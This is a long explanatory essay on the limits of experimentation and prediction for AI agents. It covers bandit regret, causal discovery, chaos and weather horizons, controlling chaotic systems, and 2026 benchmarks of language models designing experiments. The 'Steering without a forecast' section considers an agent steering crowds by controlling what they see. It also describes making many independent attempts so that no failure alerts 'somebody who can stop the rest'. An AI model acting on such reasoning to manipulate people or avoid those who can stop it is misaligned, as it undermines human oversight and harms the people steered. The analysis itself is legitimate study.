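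An agent can get around these bounds if it doesn't have to give an answer in every case. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy let the learner abstain and count each abstention as 0.49 of an error, when a random guess makes 0.5 errors on average. For thresholds, the number of questions the learner must ask then grows only as the square of log(1/ε), whatever the noise and even if no rule fits. This matters for AI because an agent can often choose plans that avoid the doubtful cases. The engineer doesn't need to know whether a bracket is more likely to break at 500 kg or 501 kg if she can use a stronger one for anything that heavy.

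### Learning while the results count

So far the agent has learned first and acted later. Often, though, the outcome of each trial matters in itself, as when a doctor compares two treatments on real patients. The doctor can explore, by giving a treatment to learn more about it, or exploit, by giving the one that looks best so far. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines has to find the best one by playing them.

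Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how much exploring an agent can't avoid. They measured its cost by regret, the difference between what the agent earns on average and what it would have earned by always choosing the best option. If the results are normally distributed with variance σ², and an option is worse than the best by Δ, then over a long series of *n* trials the agent has to try that option at least about

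2σ² ln *n* / Δ²

times. The ratio from the noise rule appears again, multiplied by a logarithm. The bound applies to any method whose regret grows more slowly than every power of *n*, whatever the options turn out to be. A method that always picked the first option would escape the bound when that option happened to be best, but would do terribly otherwise.

Suppose a factory uses the two catalysts that differ by 1 point, with the same noise as before. Over 10,000 runs, it has to use the worse one about 460 times. Over a million runs, that rises only to about 690, or 0.07% of the total. The number keeps growing because the factory is never certain which catalyst is better, and a wrong choice would affect more runs in a longer series. Lai and Robbins also found a method that achieves the bound. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's estimate, and keeps testing an apparently worse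 option as long as that total is at least as high as the current leader's estimate. The margin shrinks as the agent tests the option and grows slowly as the series gets longer.

An agent with many trials ahead can therefore learn while losing very little per trial, but one with few trials has no such guarantee. Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) proved that for every method and every number of trials, there is some pair of options for which the method does almost as badly as guessing. With ordinary noise, this matters less, because two options that are hard to tell apart in the available trials can't differ by much on average.

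Prior knowledge can even remove the need to keep exploring. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) studied an agent choosing between two options. The agent knows the better option's average result and the gap between the two averages, but not which option is which. Its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it continues. So an AI that could work out from theory how well the best option should perform would need fewer trials to recognise it.

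### When clever questions gain little

Adapting each measurement to the earlier results does not always help a great deal. *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) proves this, contradicting a common assumption among people who design measurements, which the paper calls a "folk theorem". The proof concerns a list of *n* unknown numbers, at most *k* of which are nonzero. A radio receiver faces a similar problem when only a few of many frequencies carry a signal. Each measurement returns a weighted sum of all the numbers, plus noise of variance σ², and the agent chooses the weights subject to a limit on their overall size.

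An agent that fixes *m* suitable random measurements in advance can reach an average squared error of about (*k*/*m*) log(*n*) σ². Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that in the worst case no strategy, adaptive or not, can get the error below a constant times (*k*/*m*)σ². Adapting the measurements can therefore remove at most the logarithm, which is about 14 for a million frequencies, and possibly a constant factor. If 100 of those frequencies were active and the agent could find them with the first half of its measurements, concentrating the rest on them would cut the error by a factor of thousands. But when signals are faint, the agent uses up its measurements before it has found where they are. It can find strong signals early and then concentrate on them.

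Computing time is another limit. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) considers an agent that can ask how a hidden rule classifies any example it chooses, and must then predict how the rule classifies a new one. The paper proves that no efficient method can do this for some types of rule, including general logical formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", if at least one of three mathematical problems behind well-known encryption schemes is hard. One of the three is breaking RSA encryption.

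The proof uses an efficient learner to break an encryption system. Some encryption systems are designed to stay secure even if an attacker can have any messages it chooses decrypted before it sees the one it has to break. Suppose each message encrypts a single bit, and the hidden rule is "this message decrypts to 1". A logical formula of reasonable size can express that rule, so an efficient learner of such formulas could ask for decryptions, learn the rule and break the system. If the system is secure, no such learner exists.

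The difficulty is in computing what the answers imply, not in getting enough information. An agent with unlimited computing time could break the code, and the proof no longer applies if the agent can solve the underlying mathematical problems. The result also depends on the type of rule. Efficient methods that can ask questions can learn a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. Angluin and Kharitonov note that without questions, learning one is as hard as certain code-breaking problems.

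### How many experiments does it take to find causes?

The man with the diary couldn't tell by observation whether coffee or work was spoiling his sleep. Observation can also leave the direction of cause unclear. If two quantities rise and fall together, the first may be affecting the second or the second the first, and both possibilities can fit the same records perfectly. With many variables, the agent has to learn the whole causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects.

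In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many experiments this takes. Suppose an agent sets one variable at random, as the man did with his coffee. If a second variable still varies with the first no matter which other variables the agent holds fixed, the first directly affects the second. If not, either the second directly affects the first or there is no direct link between them, and the agent needs another experiment to find out which. It can randomise the second variable instead, or randomise neither and check whether they are directly linked.

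An agent that can randomise only one variable at a time needs at most *N* − 1 experiments for *N* variables, when *N* is more than 2. In the worst case it needs all *N* − 1, even if it chooses each experiment using the results of earlier ones. If it can randomise any number of variables at once, about log₂(*N*) + 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case it needs that many.

The saving again comes from halving. Suppose there are eight variables, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. In the first experiment the agent randomises the four variables whose first digit is 1, in the second those whose second digit is 1, and in the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so in at least one experiment the agent randomises one of them and not the other. A final round of plain observation shows which pairs are directly linked. Counting that round, the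 agent needs four experiments instead of seven. For 1,000 genes, it would need 10 instead of 999, or about 265 if it could randomise at most ten genes at a time.

These counts depend on the strong assumptions that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or bias in how the agent selects its sample. A hidden common cause, like the hard days in the coffee example, could make the agent see a link in the observation round that doesn't exist. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent of which, as though the agent had unlimited data. In practice, each of the ten experiments on 1,000 genes would consist of many measurements. With hundreds of genes randomised at once, the effect of any one could be small compared with the variation the others cause, and by the noise rule the agent would then need far more measurements in each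 experiment.

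## What stays unpredictable however many experiments are run?

An AI can use experiments to learn the rules behind an event and how often each outcome occurs, but it may still be unable to predict a particular outcome, such as where a storm will be in three weeks or which song will become a hit. By contrast, the breaking load of a bracket and the yield of a catalyst don't change while the AI measures them, so with enough trials it can find them as precisely as it likes.

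### The prediction horizon

Because errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, an initial error *e*₀ becomes *e*₀ exp(λ*t*) after time *t*, where λ, known as the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast they grow. A forecast stops being useful once the error reaches the largest the agent can tolerate. Solving for that time gives the prediction horizon:

*t* = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error).

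Heninger derives the limit for pinball from the geometry of the table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between disks is at least 5 cm. If the ball arrives a small distance *d* to one side of its intended path, it meets the curved surface at an angle that is wrong by at least *d*/*R*, and the bounce doubles this error to 2*d*/*R*. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, it is at least 2*Ld*/*R* off course. Since 2*L*/*R* is at least 5, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

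Each bounce multiplies the error by five, so a player who can place the ball to within 0.1 mm and tolerate an error of 2 cm can predict at most ln(200)/ln(5), or about 3.3 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely adds only ln(1,000)/ln(5), or about 4.3 bounces. Even with a starting error the size of an atom, the player could predict just under 12. Each bounce uses up log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of the player's information about the ball's position, and the thousandfold better measurement adds about ten bits.

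A few thousand launches on this table would still teach the player how far apart the disks are, how long a ball usually stays between them and how fast errors grow. But they would not show where the next ball will be after 15 bounces, because that depends on details of its launch that the earlier launches can't reveal.

### Could the weather be worse than chaotic?

If quantum mechanics set no limit, a pinball player could predict any number of bounces by starting with a small enough error. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that some fluids can't be predicted this way. Two almost identical states of such a fluid become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a fixed time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

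Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why with a simple sum. Suppose forecasters can predict storms seven days ahead, and then halve the size of the smallest features their computer model represents. Small eddies change faster than large ones. If errors in the newly visible features grow twice as fast as in the old ones, the improvement adds only three and a half days. Halving the size again adds half as much again, and so on:

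7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days.

The horizon never passes 14 days, however fine the model becomes. If errors grew equally fast at every size, each halving would add the same amount of time and the horizon would have no limit, as in the pinball formula. Lorenz's conclusion therefore depends on how much energy the small eddies carry, which determines how fast they turn over. In his own model, the horizon was about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. When Palmer was writing, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion have such a limit.

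AI weather models have reopened the question. They learn from about 40 years of past weather to calculate the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for starting states from which one such model, GraphCast, would stay accurate for longer than two weeks. They made two forecasts for every day of 2020, compared each with the actual weather, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They then reran the forecast and repeated the process many times. The final changes were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere. These changes cut the forecast error on day 10 by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in each of the 732 cases. In 61 cases calculated with greater numerical precision, some skill remained after 33 days.

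Vonich and Hakim could not use their method to forecast a month ahead, because it needs the later weather as an input. A forecaster could know the average change to the starting states in advance, but making that change reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the gain came from changes specific to each date, which Vonich and Hakim could find only in hindsight.

The new starting states also may not have been closer to the truth. When Vonich and Hakim fed them to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error on day 4 fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather can't use all of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but some of the changes were probably cancelling out GraphCast's own mistakes. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a follow-up, supports this. They left the starting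 state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, and the forecasts improved by about as much. A better fit to past weather therefore doesn't show whether the measurements or the model was wrong. They had more success when they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, which shrank the gap between the two models' gains from 64% to 10%.

The models may also lack the mechanism behind Lorenz's limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, point out that AI weather models learn from coarse snapshots taken hours apart, which leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest. They ran four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps from 24 hours to one hour. With shorter steps, tiny errors grew much faster, more as they do in physics-based models, and the length of a useful forecast fell from 9.3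 days to 2.0. Part of that fall may have another cause, since the one-hour version runs 24 times for each day of forecast and its own mistakes build up. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that newer AI models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

A model that leaves out small-scale error growth can't show that the real atmosphere lacks it. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts were checked against real weather, and that small errors may have little effect on large patterns. The dispute is unresolved, but AI models have already overcome a different supposed information limit, which turned out to be a limit of the method. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one older estimate was that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take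 about 10³⁰ years of data. The models work with about 40, partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without following each one.

### What well-chosen measurements add to a forecast

Weather services already use something like optimal experimental design. Before a big storm, they work out where extra measurements would most improve the forecast and send aircraft there to release dropsondes, instruments that take readings as they fall. *A Review of Targeted Observations* (Majumdar, 2016) found that outside the tropics these measurements typically reduced the average forecast error by less than 10%. In the tropics, they usually improved forecasts of where cyclones would go. Older studies had found large gains, but *The impact of targeted observations from 2011 Winter Storms Reconnaissance* (Hamill, Yang and colleagues, 2013) suggests that extra readings later added less because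 the regular network had grown denser and forecasting systems had improved.

The most convincing tests run the same forecast twice, once with the extra data and once without. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, does this for atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the American west coast. In the 2024 season, dropsondes improved its rain forecasts there by about 2–3%. The gain can be much larger for strong atmospheric rivers, when it matters most. *Evaluation of GFSv16 for Near-Real-Time Data Impact Studies* (Tallapragada, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error in forecast rain fell by about 20–40% for those in 2022.

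Hurricane forecasts show a similar range of improvement. Data from small drones improved forecasts of a storm's strength by about 10% in ten tropical cyclones between 2022 and 2025, according to NOAA's *New drone data improves hurricane intensity forecasts*. Nolan (2025) reports in *New Study Shows Hurricane Hunter Flights Significantly Increase Forecast Accuracy* that University at Albany researchers found forecasts of Atlantic storms' tracks were up to 24% more accurate when made just after a research flight than when made without one. NOAA doesn't choose at random which storms to fly into, so differences between the storms may explain some of that gain.

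Errors in the position and strength of ordinary storm systems double about every three days, so by the horizon formula, a forecast with 10% less error stays useful for about 11 hours longer. The extra hours can help a city decide whether to evacuate, but they are too few to help anyone who needs to know next month's weather.

### Hit songs and life outcomes

Social events can also be unpredictable because people copy one another. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) with a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors chose without knowing what others had chosen. The site randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each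 song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

Different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs, judged by the choices of listeners who couldn't see the counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among those listeners, first in one world and 40th in another. When the site made popularity more prominent by listing the songs in order of downloads, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

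A record company that ran eight trial markets would learn how widely a song's success varies, but not how the song will do in the real market, which is in effect one more market like the trials. Suppose the song tops the chart in two of the eight. The company might put its chance of topping the real chart at one in four, give or take about 15 percentage points. With 800 trial markets, it could narrow that margin to 1.5 points. But if the chance really is one in four, about 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the real market will remain however many trials the company runs. It would do better to watch early downloads in the real market, since they affect what comes later.

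A second well-known study is weaker evidence about experiments because it didn't include any. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how about 4,000 American families would be doing when a child was 15. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables from surveys conducted between the child's birth and age nine. They predicted six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether a parent had lost a job, and whether a parent had taken job training.

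The organisers scored predictions on families whose results the teams hadn't seen. A score of 0 meant no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 meant perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables that an expert had picked. The error also depended far more on the family than on the team's method.

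This supports the claim that cleverness adds little when the data are fixed, at least with the methods available in 2020. It doesn't show that lives are unpredictable to someone who can collect more data. The teams couldn't ask a family another question, check on the child at 14 or offer the family money to see what changed. They also had few families for so many variables, and a larger sample might have revealed patterns they couldn't detect in this one.

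### Targets that move

Experiments also lose value when the thing under study changes. Suppose the chemist wants to know the current yield of one catalyst, and single runs still vary by 5 percentage points. Her raw material is changing too, so the true yield drifts at random by about 0.1 points between runs. If she averages only a few runs, noise spoils the estimate, and if she averages many, most of them are out of date. If σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² that of the drift per run, the average of the last *n* runs has an error variance of about

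σ²/*n* + τ²*n*/3.

The best choice is *n* = √3 σ/τ, which is about 87 runs here and leaves a typical error of 0.76 points. Giving recent runs more weight lowers the error to 0.7, and she can't get below that however long she continues. Running 100 reactors side by side would cut the error only about threefold, whereas a hundred times as many runs would cut it tenfold if the yield didn't drift. The calculation also requires her to know how fast the yield drifts. In the harder kinds of chaos that Heninger and Johnson describe, the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so she would not know how quickly her old data were becoming outdated.

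In markets, acting on a discovery can make it obsolete. The finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns that academic papers had reported to predict share returns. After the period a paper studied but before its publication, trading on its pattern earned 26% less than the paper had found. After publication, it earned 58% less. They reasoned that chance findings could explain at most the first 26%, and that the further fall came from investors who had read the papers. The patterns didn't vanish completely, so a trader who finds one first and keeps quiet can profit for a while. A trader with a lot of money has less time, because large purchases move the price.

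An opponent can go further and change on purpose. A burglar who works through the 1,000 possible codes of an ordinary lock needs about 500 tries on average. If the lock picks a new code at random after every failure, he learns nothing from his failures and needs 1,000 tries on average, with a 37% chance that he still won't have opened it after 1,000. A person can get the same protection by acting at random. If a penalty taker shoots left or right on the toss of a coin, the goalkeeper can learn nothing from past matches except that there is no pattern. But most people are bad at behaving randomly, and a defender who does not notice the probing has no reason to change anything.

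### Steering without a forecast

The main reply to the argument from unpredictability is that an agent can often get what it wants without knowing what will happen, for example by correcting errors as they appear. Heninger describes expert pinball players who repeatedly catch the ball on a flipper and aim it again. Each catch removes the accumulated error, so they never need to predict 12 bounces ahead.

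In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small corrections can make a chaotic system behave regularly. A chaotic system passes near many regular patterns that it could follow forever if nothing disturbed it. These patterns are unstable, so it soon leaves them. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke proposed waiting until the system comes close to a desired pattern, then nudging it back each time it starts to leave.

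A cage of insects is a simple example. Let *x* be the population as a fraction of the most the cage can hold, and suppose the next generation's population is *rx*(1 − *x*), with *r* = 4. A population of exactly 0.75 would stay there, but any small deviation doubles with each generation, and the population soon fluctuates chaotically. A keeper who can measure the population to within 0.0001 can forecast it to within 0.1 for only about ten generations.

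If she can also change *r* by up to 1%, perhaps by adjusting the food, she can hold the population near 0.75 indefinitely. She needs only the same measurements that gave her a ten-generation forecast. She waits until the population happens to fall within about 0.004 of 0.75, which takes about 180 generations on average. From then on, she cancels each deviation she counts by changing *r* by about 10.7 times that deviation. Her counting errors still cause small deviations, but the population stays within about 0.0002 of the target, and her changes to *r* stay below 0.1%.

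The method doesn't need a full theory of the system, because an agent can learn from past measurements how the system behaves near the pattern. In the same year, the physicist William Ditto and colleagues used it to steady a magnetic ribbon that was bending chaotically. It does have other requirements:

- The agent needs something to adjust, and must know what the adjustment does. Experiments can teach it this.
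- It has to measure often enough. Control theorists have proved that if errors grow by a factor *g* per step, the controller must receive at least log₂ *g* bits per step on average. That is one bit per generation for the insects.
- It has to act quickly. If each count reaches the keeper three generations late, the error in it has already grown eightfold, and after a ten-generation delay it has grown a thousandfold.
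- Outside shocks must be small enough to correct. A large one throws the system off the pattern, and the wait starts again.
- The goal has to be a pattern that the system can follow. The keeper can hold the population at 0.75 with tiny changes, but not at 0.6.

Nobody can yet do this with the weather, where the agent would need measurements and effective nudges across a whole region. Steering a crowd may be easier. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reports a later Music Lab experiment with 12,207 people, in which the download counts were reversed so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although nobody could have forecast each listener's choice. But some of the best songs recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Salganik and Watts could do this because they controlled what every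 visitor saw. An agent without that control would have to find another way to influence the counts.

An agent that can't control what happens can still choose a plan that works across many outcomes. Relief agencies used to wait for a flood or storm to strike before sending help, because single forecasts were unreliable. Now, Palmer writes, they get a probability from many forecasts with slightly different starting states, and they send supplies early if that probability passes a threshold set in advance. If sending supplies costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million in losses if the storm comes, an agency should act whenever the probability is above 20%. It can do this without knowing whether the storm will come, but its probabilities must be reliable and it must be able to afford the false alarms, which will be four out of five alarms when the probability is right at the threshold.

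If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 60 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success, even though nobody can tell beforehand which it will be. The agent needs enough resources for all 60 attempts, and no failure can ruin the agent or alert somebody who can stop the rest. The attempts must also fail for separate reasons, because if all 60 rely on the same mistaken assumption, they may all fail.

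These replies refute the premise that an agent must predict events to control them, but they don't help with every goal. Nobody can release an ordinary balloon today and be confident it will be over a particular town in a month. Loon, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, kept balloons near a chosen place for weeks by moving them up or down into winds that blew the right way. This required frequent measurements, a pump to change each balloon's height and a radio link that nobody cut.

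## How well do today's AI models choose experiments?

The ideal agents in the earlier examples calculate the value of each experiment before choosing one. Today's AI agents are mostly language models, which learned from text and usually choose experiments by judgement, as a person would. In 2026, researchers tested that judgement with several benchmarks, sets of standard tasks for comparing models. The best models can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person, but they are less reliable when measurements are noisy or a problem has more than one cause.

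### Searching real laboratory data

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) contains six research campaigns built from published laboratory studies. In one, an agent looks for improved versions of a bacterial enzyme that breaks down DNA. It has four rounds of 96 tests, enough to try 1.9% of the 20,000 variants available. After each round, a program returns the original laboratory's measurements. The other campaigns concern a sensor for lead, two kinds of catalyst, the conditions for a chemical reaction, and magnetic alloys, and they allow enough tests to try 4% to 11% of the candidates. For one of the catalysts, the results come from a computer model instead of the laboratory's records.

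An agent must pass two gates. The discovery gate requires it to find enough good candidates, and the learning gate requires it to write a program that ranks candidates it had no chance to test. In the enzyme campaign, the agent needs to find 190 good variants, while random choices would find about 76. The variants must also come from at least 175 families, so the agent can't pass by testing near-copies of one success.

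Wen and Liu tested ten models, each inside a coding agent, software that lets a model write and run programs. Each model attempted each campaign three times, and 51 of the 180 attempts passed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of its 18 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. No other model passed more than 8, and the weakest passed none. Each GPT-6 Astra attempt took about half an hour and cost about $11, while an expert would need an estimated 8 to 12 hours.

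Of the 129 failed trials, 29 missed only the discovery gate, 34 missed only the learning gate, and 66 missed both. Some agents searched too narrowly. The magnetic alloys have two separate groups of good candidates, and the scientific literature points to one of them. In 9 of 30 trials, the agent never reached the other group. In one enzyme trial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 good variants, but they came from only 142 families. Other agents learned too slowly. In the lead-sensor campaign, which allows only 30 tests, 70% of the agents' first-round choices were good in the successful trials, while agents in the failed trials reached that rate only in the last round.

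For each campaign, Wen and Liu also wrote a reference program that follows a strategy a scientist would recognise, such as sampling widely and then concentrating on what works. These programs pass all six campaigns, which shows that an agent could succeed with simple methods. In the enzyme campaign, for example, the program found 278 good variants with a statistical model that pools the effects of changes at the same position. Comparing the programs' results with the models' isn't fair, though, because the pass marks were set so that the programs would clear them by at least 10%. When Wen and Liu redrew the data for four of the campaigns, the programs passed between 75% and 97% of the time. Standard methods aren't always enough either, since in one of the catalyst campaigns, the procedure that the original scientists had used to choose experiments found only four of the seven good candidates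 required.

Some of the failures were narrow, and GPT-6 Astra would have passed 17 of its 18 trials if the pass marks had been 10% lower. But other features of the test may have inflated the models' scores. The data are public, so a model may have memorised some of them. The agents could also search the web, although Wen and Liu blocked known sources of the answers. In five of the six campaigns, the agents chose only among experiments that the original scientists had already run.

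### New candidates or repeat tests?

A high reading may come from a good candidate or from luck, so an agent with noisy measurements has to divide its budget between testing new candidates and repeating earlier measurements. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) measured how five language models do this in a simulation called Wellocate. Each candidate is a string of four letters, like a short stretch of protein. There are 160,000 candidates, and only 7% of them work at all. Repeated readings of the same candidate vary by about 7%. The agent has 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and then names the candidate it thinks is best.

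Karim and Keon compared the models with a simple script. In each round, the script re-tests its current best candidate a fixed number of times and uses the other tests on candidates that differ from it by one letter. They used one synthetic set of values and two real ones, measured on the proteins GB1 and PhoQ. They scrambled the proteins' letters so that no model could answer from memory. In all three sets, the best possible candidate scores 8.76.

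| Agent | Tests spent on repeats, synthetic data | Final pick, synthetic data | Final pick, GB1 | Final pick, PhoQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.12 | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 4.78 | 1.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 6.36 | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 4.90 | 1.72 |
| Simple script | 24% | 7.87 | 6.09 | 2.05 |

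On the synthetic data, three models repeated too many measurements, which used up most of their budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few, and in 78% of campaigns it picked a candidate it had measured only once. All five models picked slightly worse candidates than the script did. The gap was small because every campaign started from a candidate worth 6.87. The differences were much larger on GB1, where two models found almost nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the script there, though its lead may be due to chance. On PhoQ, three models were about level with the script and two did worse.

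The right number of repeats depends on how far apart the best candidates are. In the synthetic data, the ten best differ by at most a third of the noise's standard deviation, so one reading that is high by chance can easily make the wrong candidate look best. In GB1 the ten best are spread over about three standard deviations, and in PhoQ over nearly seven, so one reading is usually enough. The script did best on both proteins when it repeated at most 1% of its tests.

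The three models still spent between half and nearly all of their tests on repeats when Karim and Keon made every reading exact, so that a repeat could teach nothing. Noise therefore doesn't explain the repetition. Neither a running summary of the results nor an explanation of how the values were built changed the share of repeats by more than five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates worked much better. On GB1, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign, the list improved their final picks by more than 3 units. It seems these two models had kept repeating tests because they couldn't generate new candidates worth trying.

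The list barely helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already tried many candidates. More reasoning didn't help either. The model sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before one round and still relied on single readings. Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns on the synthetic data, using the last round to re-test its leading candidates. This recovered only about a quarter of what the model had lost by naming the wrong candidate.

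These results are weaker evidence about the best current agents, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 date from 2025 and none of the five models had tools. A coding agent could list the untried candidates with a few lines of code. The script also had an advantage, because Karim and Keon chose its number of repeats for each data set after seeing which worked best.

### Finding the cause of a problem

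An agent can find a good catalyst without knowing why it works, but to repair a faulty system it usually has to find the cause. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tests whether models can work out which variables affect which. Each problem has four to seven variables. The agent sees 15 to 50 observations and can then intervene by setting one variable at a time, with few or no interventions beyond the number it needs. It draws arrows from causes to effects, and its score combines the share of its arrows that are correct with the share of the true arrows that it finds.

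A standard algorithm with a simple rule for choosing the next intervention scored 42.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, about the same as random guessing (23.6%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, at 36.1%, when it couldn't intervene. On some problems it may have dropped correct conclusions after misreading the results of its interventions.

This is weak evidence about today's best models. Both models are older, and there were only 48 problems. The benchmark has only straight-line relations and no hidden causes, which suits the algorithm. The graphs also contain so many arrows that a random guess often gets some right. Deb and colleagues present the results mainly as a check on the benchmark.

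*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder test. The output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has fallen, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. It can change about 25 controls in any combination, and each experiment measures 400 units. The controls have realistic names, but their effects were assigned at random, so memorised facts help little. To succeed, the agent must recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the cause.

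GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models, which anyone can download, stayed below 4%. Most open-weight models tested a control that mattered by itself in fewer than half of the cases. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination. Once an agent had tried a repair that worked, it almost always recommended that repair, so the difficulty was mostly in choosing the experiment.

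In some cases two controls worked mainly in combination, so testing either one alone revealed little. This resembles the earlier example of the sensor and its wiring, where an agent that looks only one step ahead skips both experiments. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 61% of these cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3%. When two independent causes each explained part of the loss, no model found a full repair in more than 6% of cases.

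Models can do much better when someone else decides what to investigate. Chen and colleagues also set simpler questions that named the effect or probability to work out. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of them correctly, although it almost never repaired a system. GPT-6 Astra was the best at repairs but answered only 62% of the questions correctly with the same software.

### Learning the rules of a game

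The most impressive results come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026. An agent sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of legal actions, but has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, so every early move is an experiment. The score compares the number of actions it takes on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game. An agent that wastes moves scores badly even if it finishes, and 100% means it completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

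When the benchmark appeared, the best model scored 0.51%. By July the record was 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He also reports a November score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

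A model's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with a second harness that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and shortens long conversations. With this harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Because the same model scored lower with the standard harness, much of that shortfall came from losing track of what it had already learned. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with the second harness.

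A harness can also make a model follow a scientific method. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use the program to plan its moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% without this harness and 95% with it. Some of the gain came from rerunning games that had gone badly and keeping the better score. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with a different agent system.

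These abilities no longer depend on access to the largest companies' models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the research group Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. ARC Prize released the results on December 4. The winning programs are open source and can run offline.

The games are easier than most science in that the agent sees the grid exactly and people designed them for other people to solve. GPT-6 Astra's 43% on the repair problems is probably closer to what it can do when results are noisy and some of the data are misleading. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the model impressive but argues that the key question is how robustly it can model a new environment. He expects many problems in open-ended real-world tasks.

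### Does the weakness disappear when software helps to choose?

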